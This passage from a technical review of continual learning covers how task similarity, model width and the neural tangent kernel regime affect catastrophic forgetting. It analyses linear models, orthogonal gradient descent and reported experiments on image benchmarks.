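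Goldfarb and Hand (2023) also trained neural networks on ten permuted MNIST tasks in sequence. The networks had two hidden layers of 400, 1,200, 2,000, 2,800 or 3,600 units each. The smallest had about 480,000 weights and the largest about 15.8 million, compared with 60,000 training images. They compared plain SGD with synaptic intelligence and elastic weight consolidation, two methods that penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Average accuracy under plain SGD dropped significantly over the ten tasks, but widening the network achieved a significant fraction of the specialized methods' gains.

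Differences in setup complicate the comparison between methods. Goldfarb and Hand trained elastic weight consolidation for 20 passes per task and the other two methods for 5, and they ran it only up to a width of 2,000 because of the computation it required. The hyperparameter table in their 2022 preprint lists 50% dropout (randomly switching off units during training) for plain SGD and none for the other methods, while the published table does not mention dropout. None of this affects the comparison between widths under plain SGD.

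The experiment in which greater width reduced forgetting also used more than the two tasks the theorem covers. Goldfarb and Hand confirmed an earlier finding that fully connected networks barely forget when they learn only two permuted tasks. They also acknowledge that some researchers regard permuted tasks as a best case for continual learning.

### How rotation and model size interact

A complete rotation makes the tasks as different as possible. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) also studies partial rotations, which rotate the inputs only within a random subspace containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the $p$ dimensions. At $\alpha=0$ the tasks are identical, and at $\alpha=1$ the rotation is complete. The fraction of directions in weight space that one task leaves free is $\beta=1-n/p$, where $n$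 is the number of linearly independent examples. It is 0 when the model has just enough parameters to fit the task and approaches 1 as the model grows.

They measure forgetting by the training loss on the first task after training on the second. They average over rotations and take the worst case over the first task's inputs. In units of the untrained model's largest possible loss, the result is

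$$\alpha\big[2+\beta(\alpha^3-6\alpha^2+11\alpha-8)+\beta^2(-5\alpha^3+22\alpha^2-30\alpha+12)+\beta^3(5\alpha^3-18\alpha^2+20\alpha-6)\big],$$

up to a correction of order $1/p$. The table gives its value for several model sizes.

| Fraction of dimensions rotated ($\alpha$) | $p=n$ | $p=2n$ | $p=10n$ | $p=100n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
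| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.010 |

When the model is just large enough to fit the data ($p=n$), the formula reduces to $2\alpha$, so forgetting rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. Each task has exactly one solution, so training on the second task replaces the first solution with a rotated copy. After a complete rotation, the model's error on the first task is twice that of an untrained model.

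In a very large model, partly rotated tasks cause the most forgetting. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which peaks at $\alpha=0.5$. To see why, suppose there is a single input of length 1, the correct output is 1, and the number of dimensions is huge. The rotation leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the input's squared length in place and moves the rest into a nearly orthogonal direction, so the cosine between the old and new inputs is $1-\alpha$. After learning the old input, the model outputs $1-\alpha$ on the new one, an error of $\alpha$. Correcting that error changes the old output by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and squaring this gives the formula.

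Extra parameters therefore eliminate forgetting only if the rotation is complete. At $\alpha=0.5$, forgetting is about 0.06 whether the model has ten parameters per example or a hundred, because half of the old input's squared length stays in place in any number of dimensions. The peak at intermediate similarity appears only in very large models. At $p=10n$, forgetting rises all the way to $\alpha=1$.

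Evron and colleagues found that an angle of 45° between two tasks causes the most forgetting after a single pass, which seems to conflict with the steady rise at $p=n$. Goldfarb and colleagues explain the difference by the randomness of the rotation, which produces different angles depending on the size of the model. In two dimensions, a completely random rotation puts the second input at about 45° to the first on average. In thousands of dimensions, it puts the inputs at almost 90°, where there is almost no forgetting.

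They tested the pattern on networks by shuffling only a central square of pixels in each image. They trained a fully connected network of width 400 on up to four such tasks, using images of handwritten digits and then of letters, with 100 passes per task and 10 runs of each experiment. Forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image, covering about a third to three quarters of the pixels. The linear model's peak, at one half, lies within that range.

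Goldfarb and colleagues then reduced the width to 20 for digits and 40 for letters. The peak in forgetting became less pronounced, and completely shuffled tasks caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones, a change in the predicted direction. The width-20 network could still fit the 60,000 images, although it has only about 16,000 weights. They also found that the correlation between the tangent features of original and shuffled images fell steadily as the shuffled square grew, so the size of the square controls similarity in the linearized network.

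### Tasks that differ in their answers

Lin and colleagues give each task $i$ its own true weights $w_i^*$ instead of rotating the inputs. Each of a task's $n$ inputs consists of $p$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The error on task $i$ is the squared distance between the model's weights and $w_i^*$, which equals the noise-free test error for these inputs. Forgetting is the increase in this error since the model learned the task.

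With two tasks and $\beta=1-n/p$ as before, the expected forgetting is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_2]=-\beta(1-\beta)\lVert w_1^*\rVert^2+(1-\beta)\lVert w_2^*-w_1^*\rVert^2+\frac{\beta\,n\,\sigma^2}{p-n-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. Without noise, the formula follows from projections. Training on the first task leaves a fraction $\beta$ of the error, or $\beta\lVert w_1^*\rVert^2$. Training on the second leaves a fraction $\beta$ of that, and it also moves the weights towards $w_2^*$ in the $n$ directions that its data determine. This adds $(1-\beta)\lVert w_2^*-w_1^*\rVert^2$ to the error on the first task.

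For example, suppose both sets of true weights have length 1, there is no noise, and the model has two parameters per example. If the tasks are identical, forgetting is $-0.25$, because the second task supplies more data about the first. If the true weights are orthogonal, it is 0.75, and if they are opposite, it is 1.75. For two tasks, forgetting always rises as the true weights become less similar.

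Label noise matters most when the model has barely enough parameters to fit the data. With 100 examples, the noise term is about $1.0\,\sigma^2$ at 110 parameters, $0.5\,\sigma^2$ at 200 and $0.1\,\sigma^2$ at 1,000. Fitting noisy labels exactly distorts the model's weights, and the distortion is greatest when the model has few spare parameters.

The formula also implies that forgetting disappears as $p$ grows without limit, but only because the model learns so little that there is almost nothing to forget. With 100 parameters per example, training on the first task removes only 1% of the untrained model's error. Goldfarb and colleagues object that at high overparameterization the model of Lin and colleagues does no better than one that always outputs zero. The random-rotation model avoids this problem because a few hidden factors determine the answers, and a large model can learn those factors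 from a moderate number of examples.

### The order of the tasks

For a sequence of $T$ tasks, the expected forgetting without noise is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_T]=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[(\beta^T-\beta^i)\lVert w_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j>i}c_{ij}\lVert w_i^*-w_j^*\rVert^2\Big],$$

with $c_{ij}=(1-\beta)(\beta^{T-i}-\beta^{j-i}+\beta^{T-j})$. The coefficient $c_{ij}$ determines how much a difference between tasks $i$ and $j$ adds to forgetting, and it can be negative. Greater dissimilarity between two tasks then reduces forgetting.

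Less similar tasks can lower measured forgetting, as with the first two of four tasks. The coefficient on their dissimilarity is $(1-\beta)\beta(\beta^2+\beta-1)$, which is negative if the model has fewer than about 2.6 parameters per example. The negative part arises because forgetting subtracts the model's error on task 2 just after learning it. If task 1 was very different, the model learns task 2 less well, so its error on task 2 rises less later. Lin and colleagues also calculate the average final error over all tasks, which always increases with dissimilarity. The lower forgetting therefore results from how forgetting is measured and does not indicate a better model.

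The coefficient is smallest for tasks that are close together and early in the sequence, so the order that minimizes forgetting puts dissimilar tasks next to each other near the start. If one task differs from all the others, its best position is in the first half of the sequence but never first, and that position moves earlier as the model grows. With equal numbers of two kinds of task, alternating them is best for sequences of four and six tasks. The order that minimizes forgetting does not always minimize the average final error.

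Lin and colleagues tested these predictions with a convolutional network (a standard design for images) on MNIST. Each task was to decide whether a digit belonged to a particular set, and they controlled similarity by the overlap between sets. They averaged over three runs and found:

- With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets overlapped more.
- With four tasks, forgetting rose as the first two sets overlapped more.
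- With one unusual task among six, the best position for it was always in the first half.
- With two kinds of task in a sequence of four, an alternating order had the least forgetting of all six possible orders.

All four results match the linear model. In the two-task test, sets with no overlap require opposite answers for every image, so the network has to unlearn everything it had learned. Most pairs of real tasks would conflict much less.

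The linear formula also gives recent tasks more influence than old ones on how well the model learns a new task. Lin and colleagues therefore modified TRGP, a continual learning method that reuses knowledge from related old tasks, to give recent tasks more weight. Final accuracy rose from 96.34% to 96.75% on permuted MNIST and from 74.46% to 75.31% on CIFAR-100 split into tasks.

### Learning the same function twice

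Features in a real network are far from independent, and some vary much more across inputs than others. Karakida and Akaho account for this by using the kernel of an infinitely wide network. The target functions of their two tasks have correlation $\rho$, so the two functions are the same when $\rho=1$.

If the first task has far more data than the second, training on the first task before the second multiplies the test error on the second by about $2(1-\rho)$, compared with training on the second alone. The model has almost learned the first function, so it only has to learn the difference between the two functions. The average squared size of that difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the second function. Training on the first task therefore helps with the second if $\rho$ is above one half and hurts if it is below.

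If both tasks have plenty of data, even a slight difference between their functions causes forgetting. The model ends up close to the second function, so its error on the first task is about $2(1-\rho)$ times the untrained model's error. At a similarity of $\rho=0.95$, that is 10%, up from almost zero before training on the second task.

When the two functions are identical and the tasks have equal amounts of noiseless data, training on the second task always improves the model. Karakida and Akaho call this self-knowledge transfer. Sequential training also gives lower error than averaging two models trained separately on the two datasets, and the error keeps falling with more tasks of the same size.

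Unequal amounts of data can cause forgetting even when the target function stays the same. If the first dataset is much larger than the second, training on the second multiplies the test error by about $1/(1-\gamma_B)$, where $\gamma_B$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the kernel and the size of the second dataset. For example, the error doubles when $\gamma_B=0.5$.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct weights are $(1,1)$ and the model has learned $(1,0)$. The first feature has variance 1 across test inputs and the second only 0.01, so the test error is only 0.01 even though the second weight is wrong. Now the model trains on one new example with input $(0.1,0.1)$ and correct output 0.2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and ends at $(1.5,0.5)$. The weights are now closer to the correct ones, but the test error rises to about 0.25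 because the first weight is wrong. If both features had variance 1, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. This is why the formula of Lin and colleagues, which assumes equal variances, never predicts forgetting between identical tasks without noise.

Karakida and Akaho looked for the same effects in ordinary training, using a fully connected network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained with the cross-entropy loss until the network fit each task perfectly. With 500 images per task, test error fell from task to task, and wrong labels slowed the improvement. When the first task had 10,000 images and the later ones far fewer, the error no longer fell steadily. The theory predicted the direction of these effects, even though the training was well outside its assumptions.

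### Why studies of similarity disagree

Doan and colleagues concluded that forgetting grows as two tasks become more aligned, while Evron and colleagues and Goldfarb and colleagues found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. According to the drift formula from an earlier section, the change in the old outputs depends on both the overlap between the tasks' features and the model's error on the new task, and the studies vary these two quantities differently.

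Doan and colleagues express overlap through a matrix whose singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks' tangent features. For a single later task, they bound the squared change in old predictions by

$$\sigma^2\cos^2\theta\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the old task's feature matrix, $\theta$ is the smallest principal angle and $\delta$ is the change in the weights. If $\delta$ stays the same, a smaller angle means a larger bound. But $\delta$ depends on the model's error on the new task, and that error often shrinks as the tasks align.

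Two inputs of length 1 with cosine $c$ between them are enough to show the difference. Suppose a model starts at zero and learns the old input, then the new one. If its error on the new input is $r$ before the second step, that step changes its output on the old input by $-cr$. The table gives the resulting loss on the old input under different assumptions about the answers.

| Cosine between inputs | Error on new input fixed at 1 | Correct output 1 on both | Correct outputs 1 and −1 | Worst case for an offline solution of length 1 |
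|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 1.72 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the error on the new input is fixed, more alignment always increases forgetting, as Doan and colleagues concluded. If both inputs have the same correct output, the error on the new one is $1-c$, so the loss is $c^2(1-c)^2$, which peaks at $c = 1/2$. Goldfarb and colleagues found this formula for very large models. The last column shows the case Evron and colleagues studied, where the error on the new input is at most $\sin\theta$. This limit gives the peak at 45° from the previous section.

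Joint realizability alone does not make the error shrink. In the column with opposite answers, a perfect solution exists for every cosine below 1, but it is very long when the inputs are nearly parallel, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.99. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* draws the same distinction in a linear model trained on data generated by another linear model, and reports that similar inputs with dissimilar answers are catastrophic, while dissimilar inputs with similar answers are fairly harmless.

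Lin and colleagues, and Karakida and Akaho, draw both tasks' inputs from the same distribution and vary only the answers. The overlap between the tasks' inputs therefore stays the same on average, while the error grows with the difference between the answers. As a result, forgetting rises in their two-task results as the tasks become less similar.

Upper bounds can hide these patterns. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) bound forgetting for a broader class of convex losses when the model sees each example only once. Their bounds never decrease as the distance between two tasks' best weights grows, so, as they acknowledge, the bounds cannot capture cases in which greater dissimilarity reduces forgetting. Their experiments with fully connected networks on permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100 agreed with the bounds' general trends.

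Doan and colleagues tested their prediction on 15 tasks of rotated MNIST, where each task turns the digits by a different angle. Accuracy on task 1 fell less when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix was smaller. The comparison included training methods that reduce overlap by projecting the weight updates, so it supports the claim that overlap matters but does not test what happens when the tasks themselves become more alike. Under plain SGD, the networks lost on average 29.6 points of accuracy on rotated digits and 14.9 on permuted digits. The middle columns of the table would suggest the same order, because rotated digits still share many features with the originals while permuted digits share few.

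## Does the linear approximation survive a change of task?

The linear approximation holds through any fixed number of task changes if the network is wide enough, but the width the available theorem requires grows steeply with the number of tasks. In networks of ordinary size, the tangent features move noticeably when the task changes. A network that stays near its starting weights while learning one task may still be far from them after a hundred tasks.

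### How movement adds up

Bennani and colleagues' formula for the distance that a linearized network's weights move on each task, in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, also covers training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on moving away from the previous weights. The squared distance moved on task $t$ is then

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert^2=r_t^\top(K_{tt}+\lambda I)^{-1}K_{tt}\,(K_{tt}+\lambda I)^{-1}r_t,$$

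where $r_t$ is the residual, the correct outputs minus the network's outputs before it trains on the task. The part of the residual along an eigenvector of $K_{tt}$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ contributes its squared size times $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)^2$. Without a penalty, a residual of size 1 along an eigenvector with $\mu=0.01$ costs a squared distance of 100. With $\lambda=1$ it costs about 0.01, but the network then corrects only 1% of that error. The penalty saves the most movement on the patterns that are slowest to learn, and it does so by leaving them almost unlearned.

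The distance $D$ between the weights and their initial values depends on the directions of the training steps. A hundred steps of length 1 move the weights a distance of 100 if they all point the same way and 10 if they are mutually perpendicular. For a network with one hidden layer of width $m$ in the NTK parameterization, the gap between the network and its linearization is at most of order $D^2/\sqrt m$.

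In the earlier example with 10,000 hidden units, each weight moved by about 0.01 to change the output by 1. The total distance was therefore about 1, and the linear approximation had an error of about 0.01. After 100 tasks with perpendicular steps of that length, $D^2$ is 100 and the error can reach 1, which is as large as the change in output that each task requires. Reducing the error to 0.01 again would take 100 million hidden units.

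If the tasks are jointly realizable, the weights of a linearized network never move further from their start than twice the length of the offline solution. Repeating the same ten tasks a thousand times does not raise this limit, but new tasks do, because the offline solution has to fit them as well. If each task has tangent features orthogonal to those of the others and needs a step of length 1, the offline solution has length $\sqrt T$ after $T$ tasks. The linear approximation is therefore much less reliable over a long sequence of new tasks than over a long sequence of repeated ones.

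### The width that a sequence requires

In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, Taheri and colleagues worked out how much a finite network forgets in one case. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ units that square their inputs, and only the weights into these units are trained. Each task is a set of "XOR clusters" in $d$ dimensions. Examples labelled $+1$ lie around two opposite points, $\mu_+$ and $-\mu_+$, and examples labelled $-1$ lie around another opposite pair in a perpendicular direction. No linear function of the raw inputs can separate the two labels, because each label appears on both sides of the origin. Cluster centres from different tasks are perpendicular to each other.

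The network trains on $n$ examples per task with the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Let $\tau$ be the learning rate times the number of steps per task, and let $K$ now stand for the number of tasks instead of the kernel. The change in the training loss on task $k$ between learning it and finishing the sequence is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

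$$\tau\,\frac{\sqrt{K-k}}{d\sqrt n}+\tau\,\frac{\sqrt{K-k}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}+\tau^2\,\frac{K^2}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ is a power of $\log d$. The network needs $\tau$ to be about $d^2$ to learn a task, which gives the values below.

| Source of the forgetting | Size when $\tau=d^2$ | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance overlap between finite samples | $d\sqrt{(K-k)/n}$ | More examples in the later tasks |
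| Noise around the cluster centres | $\sqrt{K-k}\,/\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ | Less noise in the data |
| Finite width | $d^4K^2/\sqrt m$ | A wider network |

A linear model with the same tangent features would also have the sampling and noise terms. Only the width term comes from the failure of the linear approximation. Taheri and colleagues require a width of order $d^8K^4$ to make this term small, so doubling the number of tasks $K$ multiplies the required width by 16.

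These widths are far beyond those in the paper's experiments. With $d=75$ and three tasks, $d^8K^4$ is about $8\times10^{16}$, while the networks in that experiment had between 100 and 10,000 hidden units. More width helped at first, but going from 1,000 units to 10,000 made almost no difference. The bound also levels off as width grows, because its sampling and noise terms do not depend on width.

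The theorem probably overstates the effect of the number of tasks. The factor $K^2$ appears because the proof bounds the movement of the weights as if every gradient step pointed in the same direction. But the tasks here are perpendicular, and so are the weight changes they cause. In the paper's infinite-width formula for the weights, the squared distance from initialization is about $Kd^2/2$, not $K^2d^4$. If the same proof could use that smaller distance, a width of order $d^4K^2$ might be enough. The paper proves that order $d^4$ is enough for a single task, although with a different loss.

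For long sequences, the theorem also assumes that the number of tasks $K$ grows no faster than a power of $\log d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. If the limit were $\log d$, doubling the number of tasks would require squaring the input dimension. The noise term also rises with $\sqrt K$, and neither more data nor more width reduces it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a fixed network that keeps receiving new tasks, although a growing upper bound does not prove that forgetting grows.

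In an experiment with six tasks, the loss on task 1 rose with the number of later tasks and the number of steps spent on each, and fell when each task had more examples. An exactly linear model could produce the same pattern, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from changes in the tangent features.

The paper's bound on test error contains another effect that builds up over tasks. Taheri and colleagues compare two training runs that differ in one example from task $k$ and ask how far apart they end. Each later gradient step can magnify the difference by a factor of up to about $1+\eta/\sqrt m$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss is of order

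$$\frac{\tau}{n}\,e^{\tau(K-k+1)/\sqrt m}.$$

In an infinitely wide network, the exponential factor is 1. In one experiment with three tasks, 1,000 units and $\tau=400$, the exponent for the first task is about 38, so the bound is useless there. With 5,000 examples per task, the actual network had almost no test error on any of the tasks.

### A penalty that acts like a smaller step

Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_{k-1}\rVert^2$ does not improve these guarantees. Taheri and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width version of their setting, training with the penalty for $T$ steps ends at the same weights as training without it at a learning rate of

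$$\tilde\eta=\eta\,\frac{\alpha_T}{T},\qquad \alpha_T=\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T}{\eta\lambda}.$$

With 200 steps and $\eta\lambda=0.01$, $\alpha_T$ is about 87, so the penalty is equivalent to cutting the learning rate to 43% of its value.

The gradient never changes while the network trains on a task, because the tangent features are fixed and the outputs stay in the range where the hinge loss is linear. Every step therefore moves the weights in the same direction, and the penalty can only reduce how far they move in total.

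Under the squared loss, the gradient shrinks as the network fits the data, so the equivalence is no longer exact. The result therefore does not conflict with the proof by Cai and Diakonikolas that a penalty improves the worst-case rate when tasks repeat in a cycle. Taheri and colleagues leave open whether penalties help more in networks that learn features.

### What happens to the kernel when the task changes

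Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reactivation*, measured the kernel of real networks before and after a change of task. They trained networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with five of the ten categories in the first task and the other five in the second. The networks had 64 to 2,048 channels per layer and trained with the cross-entropy loss for up to 160 epochs on each task.

The experiments used two setups. In the lazy one, the learning rate is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, which gives nearly the same training as the NTK parameterization. The other keeps the learning rate fixed as the width grows and uses a common default initialization, so the network learns features.

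Throughout both tasks, Liu and colleagues computed the kernel on 32 images from the first task and tracked four quantities:

- The largest eigenvalue, which determines how fast the network learns the pattern it learns fastest.
- The kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the current kernel matrix and the initial one, treating each matrix as a long list of numbers.
- The kernel velocity, which applies the same distance to two nearby moments in training and divides by the time between them.
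- The kernel alignment, which is the cosine similarity between the kernel and a table showing which pairs of images share a label.

During the first task, the lazy networks behaved as the theory predicts, and the kernels of the wider ones moved less. When the second task began, the velocity spiked at every width, the largest eigenvalue dropped sharply and then slowly recovered, and the alignment changed abruptly. Liu and colleagues call this "reactivation" of feature learning. They saw the same drop and recovery in the feature-learning setup, and again at each switch when they split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two categories.

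In the lazy setup, accuracy, alignment, kernel distance and the largest eigenvalue all changed less at the task switch as the width rose from 64 to 2,048. At that width, the check mark was easiest to see at the highest learning rate, 0.001, while at lower rates the change was confined to the first few steps of the new task. The kernel recovered fastest at the middle rate, 0.0001. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had not finished learning the first task at the lowest rate and had begun to overfit at the highest.

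They also trained networks of 250, 500 and 1,000 channels on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 categories. The change at the task switch was smoother in wider networks but did not disappear, and it persisted however long the network had trained on the old task. These runs are weaker evidence about lazy networks, because the paper uses the feature-learning setup unless it states otherwise and does not describe the ImageNet100 networks as lazy.

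### New categories and new proportions

Liu and colleagues also tested which changes of task disturb the kernel. In one experiment, the first task contained ten categories from CIFAR-100 and the second contained ten categories that overlapped with them completely, partly or not at all. The more new categories the second task had, the more the kernel changed, and the first few had a disproportionately large effect. Most of the change came right after the switch, and the kernel settled within a few passes through the data.

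In the other experiment, the second task introduced no new categories. The first task drew 90% of its images from one half of CIFAR-10 and 10% from the other, and the second task changed these proportions, reversing them in the extreme case. The kernel changed much less, the largest eigenvalue moved smoothly through the switch, and the velocity stayed low.

The distance formula suggests an explanation, because a network's weights move only as far as needed to correct its errors. A network makes large errors on a category it has never trained on. If it has already seen all ten categories, even in unequal numbers, its errors are smaller and its weights move less. How much the kernel changes may therefore depend on the size of the error on the new task, which would also be large if a familiar category received a new label.

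Both experiments used the feature-learning setup and networks only 32 and 64 channels wide, so they do not show how a lazy network would respond. They also used different datasets, and neither tested a change like the pedestrian detector's, where only the scenery differs.

### Does the jump shrink to zero?

Liu and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the use of a fixed kernel in theories of continual learning, even for large networks. They call it an "unsubstantiated assumption" that a network can stay lazy when the data change. This is a fair criticism of anyone who applies the theory to a network of a given size without checking, but it doesn't contradict the infinite-width theorem.

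A sequence with a fixed number of tasks and steps is one long training run in which the examples change at set times. The proof by Jacot and colleagues requires that the error added up over training stay bounded, and this condition does not require the data to stay the same. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel should therefore stay fixed through every switch. Taheri and colleagues' bound behaves this way in their setting, since its width term goes to zero as $m$ grows while $K$ and $\tau$ stay the same. (Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear functions, so it does not strictly cover the convolutional ReLU networks in the experiments.)

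Even a nearly linear network should show a spike in kernel velocity when the task changes. Its tangent features change only while its weights move, and its weights move fast only when its errors are large. The errors are small by the end of the first task, so the kernel barely changes. The second task makes the errors large again, and the kernel changes faster. This happens at any finite width, so the spike alone does not show whether the linear approximation has failed. That depends on how much the kernel changes in total.

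In the lazy CIFAR-10 results, the total change shrank with width, as the theory predicts. The paper does not estimate how quickly it shrank, so the results do not establish that it goes to zero. If the kernel changes in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, the drop in the largest eigenvalue should be about 5.7 times smaller at 2,048 channels than at 64. The kernel distance should be about 32 times smaller, because 1 minus a cosine is proportional to the square of a small angle. A measurement that levelled off well above these values would be evidence against the theory. The prediction applies only to the lazy setup because, as Graldi and colleagues note, features keep changing at any width under μP.

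Training time complicates such a test. The networks were trained with the cross-entropy loss, which takes a network of any fixed width out of the lazy regime if it trains for long enough. It therefore matters whether we fix the width or the sequence of tasks first. For a given sequence, some width keeps the kernel as close to constant as we like, but no theorem described here guarantees that a network of given width will keep a nearly constant kernel through an endless sequence of new tasks.

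Liu and colleagues measured only the kernel among old examples, but forgetting depends on the cross-task kernel and the new task's kernel. If the old examples' kernel changes, their tangent features have changed, so the cross-task kernel has probably changed too. The experiment does not show how much extra forgetting resulted.

### Orthogonal gradient descent as a test

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), a training method that Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a more direct way to test whether changes in the features cause forgetting. After each task, the method stores the tangent features of some of the task's examples. During later tasks, it removes the part of every weight update that lies along any stored feature vector.

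In the two-weight example from the beginning of the report, OGD stores the direction $(1,0)$ after learning task A. Ordinary gradient descent on task B would lower both weights equally. OGD removes the first component of each update, so only the second weight changes, and training ends at $(1,-1)$, the offline solution.

This result holds for any jointly realizable tasks in a linear model if the method stores every example. The final weights fit all the tasks, and every update is a combination of the tasks' inputs. Only one perfect fit has that form, the one with the smallest norm. A single pass through the tasks is therefore enough to reach it, whereas ordinary training can need many passes.

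Bennani and colleagues proved the matching guarantee for a linearized network. Once the method has stored an example's tangent features, training on later tasks never changes the network's output on that example. The proof uses only that the change in the output is the inner product of the tangent features with the change in the weights, and that this product is zero by construction. Doan and colleagues later analysed OGD together with related projection methods, which reduce forgetting by restricting the overlap between tasks to the directions the projection leaves free.

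In a real network, the tangent features $g$ that the method stored for an example $x$ gradually become outdated. Since the updates have no component along $g$, the output on $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x)=\int\big(\nabla f(x;\theta)-g\big)\cdot d\theta,$$

where the integral follows the path of the weights during later training. This is at most the largest change in the tangent features times the length of the path. For a network with one output, any forgetting on stored examples therefore comes from features that moved.

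A classifier gives a less clear test of the linear approximation. Bennani and colleagues stored only the gradient of the correct category's score, so the other categories' scores can still rise and change the network's answer, even if the network is exactly linear. The guarantee also does not cover examples that the method did not store.

Their first experiment measured accuracy on stored training examples while varying the number of hidden units. They used 15 tasks of permuted or rotated digits and 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 categories each. Wider networks forgot less, as expected from the theorem if width keeps the features fixed.

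The second experiment isolates the effect of outdated features. Bennani and colleagues compared OGD with a variant, OGD+, which also keeps some examples from earlier tasks. At the end of each task, OGD+ recomputes the tangent features of these examples and adds them to the stored directions. If the features never changed, recomputing them would make no difference.

| Benchmark | Parameters per example in a task | Accuracy lost with OGD (points) | Accuracy lost with OGD+ (points) |
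|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Bird species (CUB200) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the features removed 38% of the forgetting on permuted digits and 52% on rotated digits. Outdated features therefore caused a large part of the forgetting in these small networks. On CIFAR-100 and the bird images, recomputing them made no measurable difference, and Bennani and colleagues conclude that the features of these more overparameterized networks hardly changed.

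That conclusion is plausible, but other explanations also fit the numbers. The networks still lost 21 and 13 points. If their features were fixed, this forgetting must come from examples and scores that the method did not protect. But a memory that leaves most of the forgetting in place may also be too small for it to matter whether its contents are up to date. The benchmarks differ in images, architectures and number of tasks as well as number of parameters. In the bird benchmark, most of the network was a pretrained model whose layers were frozen.

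OGD+ updates its stored directions only between tasks, so the features can still drift while the network learns a task. A-GEM, an older method, protects only one direction, the gradient of the average loss on a sample of old examples, but recomputes it at every step. Bennani and colleagues found in their extended experiments that A-GEM did better than both OGD and OGD+ on most benchmarks, and they suggest its frequent updates are the likely reason.

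OGD's use of model gradients is firmly justified only at infinite width. *A Continual Learning Algorithm Based on Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Lee, Nakamura and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for networks outside the kernel regime. *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays within that regime and studies forgetting during training as well as at convergence. It shows that a smaller cross-task kernel and a loss that changes less steeply both reduce forgetting.

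They then proposed OGD+, which recomputes the gradients on all earlier examples after each task and removes their directions from later updates. A further method, orthogonal penalized gradient descent, adds a penalty on the size of the gradient. They report that experiments on several benchmarks support their predictions. But if the kernel is fixed, as the theory assumes, the gradients on old examples never change, so recomputing them is useful only to the extent that real networks depart from the theory.

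### Bounding forgetting without a fixed kernel

Another approach is to drop the assumption of fixed features and accept a bound that depends on how training went. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, do this for any architecture whose loss has bounded slope and curvature in the weights. Their bound on the increase in an old task's training loss has two parts. The first sums the inner products between the old task's gradient and the current task's over all later steps, and forgetting is lower when the two gradients point the same way. The second covers the curvature that a linear approximation ignores.

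At a constant learning rate, the curvature part grows in proportion to the total number of steps on later tasks. If the learning rate instead falls in proportion to one over the number of steps so far, counted across the whole sequence, the curvature part stays below a fixed limit however many tasks follow. But later tasks then get very little training. The learning rates on the hundredth task add up to only about a tenth of those on the tenth.

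The bound holds whether or not the network is lazy, but we cannot use it to predict forgetting before training, because the inner products, unlike the terms of the kernel formula, depend on the path the weights take.

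## Do wider networks forget less because they are closer to linear?

Wider networks often forget less, partly because extra width can make training lazier, meaning that the network's features change less. Forgetting falls when this happens, but not necessarily to zero, because exactly linear models also forget. When the parameterization keeps the features changing at every width, extra width barely helps. The studies behind these findings appeared between 2020 and 2026, and for several years they seemed to contradict each other.

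### Width helps, depth does not

An early test found that width had almost no effect on forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split CIFAR-10 into two tasks and trained three kinds of image network at several widths, with a separate output layer for each task. They trained on each task for 30 passes through its data, enough for the networks to classify every training image correctly. The wider networks did better on each task, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width, which the researchers called surprising.

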